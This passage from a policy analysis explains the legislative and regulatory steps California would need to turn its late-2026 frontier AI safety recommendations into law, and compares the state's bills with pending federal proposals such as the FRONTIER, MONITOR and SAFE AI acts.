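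A special session avoids the waiting period. The governor can call one by proclamation, and lawmakers may then legislate only on the subjects he lists, but he cannot make them pass anything. Newsom called a special session in November 2024 to fund lawsuits against the incoming Trump administration, and it opened on the day the new Legislature took office. He signed the resulting bills about two months later. He could likewise have called a session on AI for December 7, but the 2024 timeline suggests he wouldn't have had a bill to sign by December 23. The 2024 bills mostly provided money. For an AI bill, lawmakers would also have to decide who chooses the auditors, who pays them and what counts as an emergency.

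California could never plausibly have had a law by the deadline, but the deadline still had some use because it pressured lawmakers to have text ready for the first day of the session.

### The steps from recommendation to binding rule

A legislator must first introduce a bill. Committees then examine and usually amend it, and at least 41 of the Assembly's 80 members and 21 of the Senate's 40 must approve the same text. The governor can then sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house and is rare in California.

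A law from a regular session normally takes effect on the following January 1, if at least 90 days have passed since its enactment. If Becerra signed a bill in March 2027, companies would have no new duties until January 2028. Wolffe reports that a law passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but under the constitution it would normally take effect on the 91st day after the session ends, which would be May 2 for a session that ended on January 31. For a law to take effect immediately, two-thirds of each house must vote to treat it as urgent.

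State agencies would then have to write the detailed rules. Under California's ordinary procedure, an agency publishes a draft, gives the public at least 45 days to comment and sends the final version to a state office for legal review. Lawmakers can authorize faster emergency rules, but companies would have less chance to point out mistakes. An agency's choices can matter as much as the statute. A law might require standards for testing cyberattack abilities but let the agency decide whether a model fails when it can break into a home router or only when it can break into a bank.

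Finally, the state has to designate the IVOs that would do the checking, which it can't do until it finishes the selection criteria due in May 2027.

As of December 6, lawmakers had drafts, but no bill had a number, a committee hearing or a vote. Two earlier laws had already created a legal basis for IVOs.

### What Newsom could do alone

Newsom told his San Francisco audience that he would issue an executive order the following week "amplifying" the drafted bills. The order would let agencies "fast-track their administrative work" so they could start carrying out the new laws as soon as they passed. His September order had taken the same approach, moving up the deadlines for IVO criteria and the auditor registry.

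Such an order could save several months by letting the Government Operations Agency start drafting safety standards and recruiting people who understand frontier models. But the order could not impose any of the proposed duties on companies.

Becerra could also cancel the order on his first day. Asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, Newsom "bristled", according to Wolffe, and said he was doing his job by leading his own. He may well have been doing both, because a new governor has a reason to continue the work if an agency has already hired staff and written draft standards. Becerra broadly agrees with the plan, so he is likely to welcome the head start.

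AVERI's other suggestion, using existing powers, could go a little further. On March 30, 2026, Newsom signed an order on state AI purchasing that the State of California describes as protecting civil rights and privacy. He could similarly have required any company selling a frontier model to the state to pass an outside safety audit. Large developers might accept this to keep the state's business. But a company could avoid the audit by giving up its state contracts, and the state would gain no power to shut down a model it wasn't buying.

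### The bills of December 7

Legislators introduced several bills on the first day of the new session. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, which would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, is the closest to the November report. Encode and Thomas Woodside's Secure AI Project jointly sponsored it, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, so at least one endorser's group was also working on legislation. Mowshowitz notes that Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author. This is a good sign for the bill because the speaker has considerable influence over what passes the Assembly.

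Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is more aggressive. It would limit the share of computing power that companies can spend on AI research and development, require minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. Mowshowitz says it could also lead to limits on how fast capabilities advance. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Attorney General Rob Bonta appeared with Becker to present the bill.

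A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, probably including SB 11, that would temporarily halt work on self-improving AI, create safety standards and ensure there are emergency shutdown plans. The agency had recommended only giving the state authority to cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), so some lawmakers were already asking for more than Newsom's advisers had recommended.

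White expects the session's main work to start on January 4, the day Becerra takes office. Ordinary bills often take until late summer to pass. Many of the 2026 AI bills were still awaiting Newsom's decision in mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). AB 1 will have to become law much earlier in the year if its supporters want evaluators in the labs in 2027.

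### Was California a template for Congress?

Newsom had called his plan a template for federal law. By December 4, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Two come from Democrats, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

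| | November report | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | IVOs, from training onward | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power to block models | Emergency shutdown orders | Government can block dangerous models | Approval required before release | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency halts |
| Limits on capability growth | Authority to cap RSI | No direct limit | No direct limit | Regulator can limit growth in capabilities or the inputs to development |
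| Stronger state laws | Wants a federal minimum that states can exceed | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

California's plan is closest to SAFE on limiting capability growth but closer to the other two on who does the testing. Under SAFE, federal employees would test models before a company used them internally or released them. This avoids the risk that auditors will go easy on paying clients, but the government would have to compete with AI companies for qualified testers.

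MONITOR is stricter than California's plan about releases. A company that finished a model and found no obvious danger would still have to wait for federal approval under MONITOR, while the November recommendations would require it to undergo testing and meet the state's standards but not to get a license. California's plan is stronger than FRONTIER on safety standards because FRONTIER has no binding federal ones.

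SAFE would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, in charge of its provision on capability growth. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Such a ban would be close to California's proposed cap on RSI. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, a measure that isn't among California's main recommendations.

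Despite these similarities, no sponsor appears to have credited California, and Hashim and colleagues don't mention the state in their comparison. The dates also make direct influence unlikely in several cases. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, nearly two months before Newsom ordered his report. The bill would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). On September 13, five days before Newsom signed his order, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

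SAFE's sponsors published their outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The 85-page report had come out only the day before, so they almost certainly did not base the outline on it. Schiff introduced MONITOR two weeks later. He had time to borrow from the report, but he already supported one of its main ideas.

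California may have borrowed at least one idea from Congress. The agency wants to consider a company's research spending as well as its revenue when deciding which companies face the strictest duties. The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, already tied its coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development, according to a release from Obernolte's office.

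The best evidence that California influenced Congress is that MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on IVOs. California passed a law on IVOs in September, and the federal drafters may have drawn on it. But Gillian Hadfield and the nonprofit Fathom had promoted the idea for years, so Congress and California could easily have both taken it from them. Both were also responding to the same breakouts.

The revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place, as Newsom wanted. The original version would have overridden some state rules, and Representative Scott Peters praised it for offering uniform standards instead of a patchwork of state ones. Hashim and colleagues call the change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Many advocacy groups that had written to Senate leaders in September also wanted this outcome, and there is no evidence that Newsom's report caused the change.

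Newsom's complaint that Trump leaves AI companies to police themselves had also become harder to defend by early December. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. They also say MONITOR's approval requirement would formalize what the administration was already doing. A White House deadline is easier to abandon than a statute, but this one could have outside auditors working before California designates its first IVO.

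The current Congress ends on January 3, and its unfinished bills expire with it, so sponsors will have to introduce all three federal proposals again. Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after enactment. If California's lawmakers pass AB 1 in 2027, the state could have evaluators at work well before a federal system begins. Congress could then see how they performed, which would make California a more useful template than it was in November.
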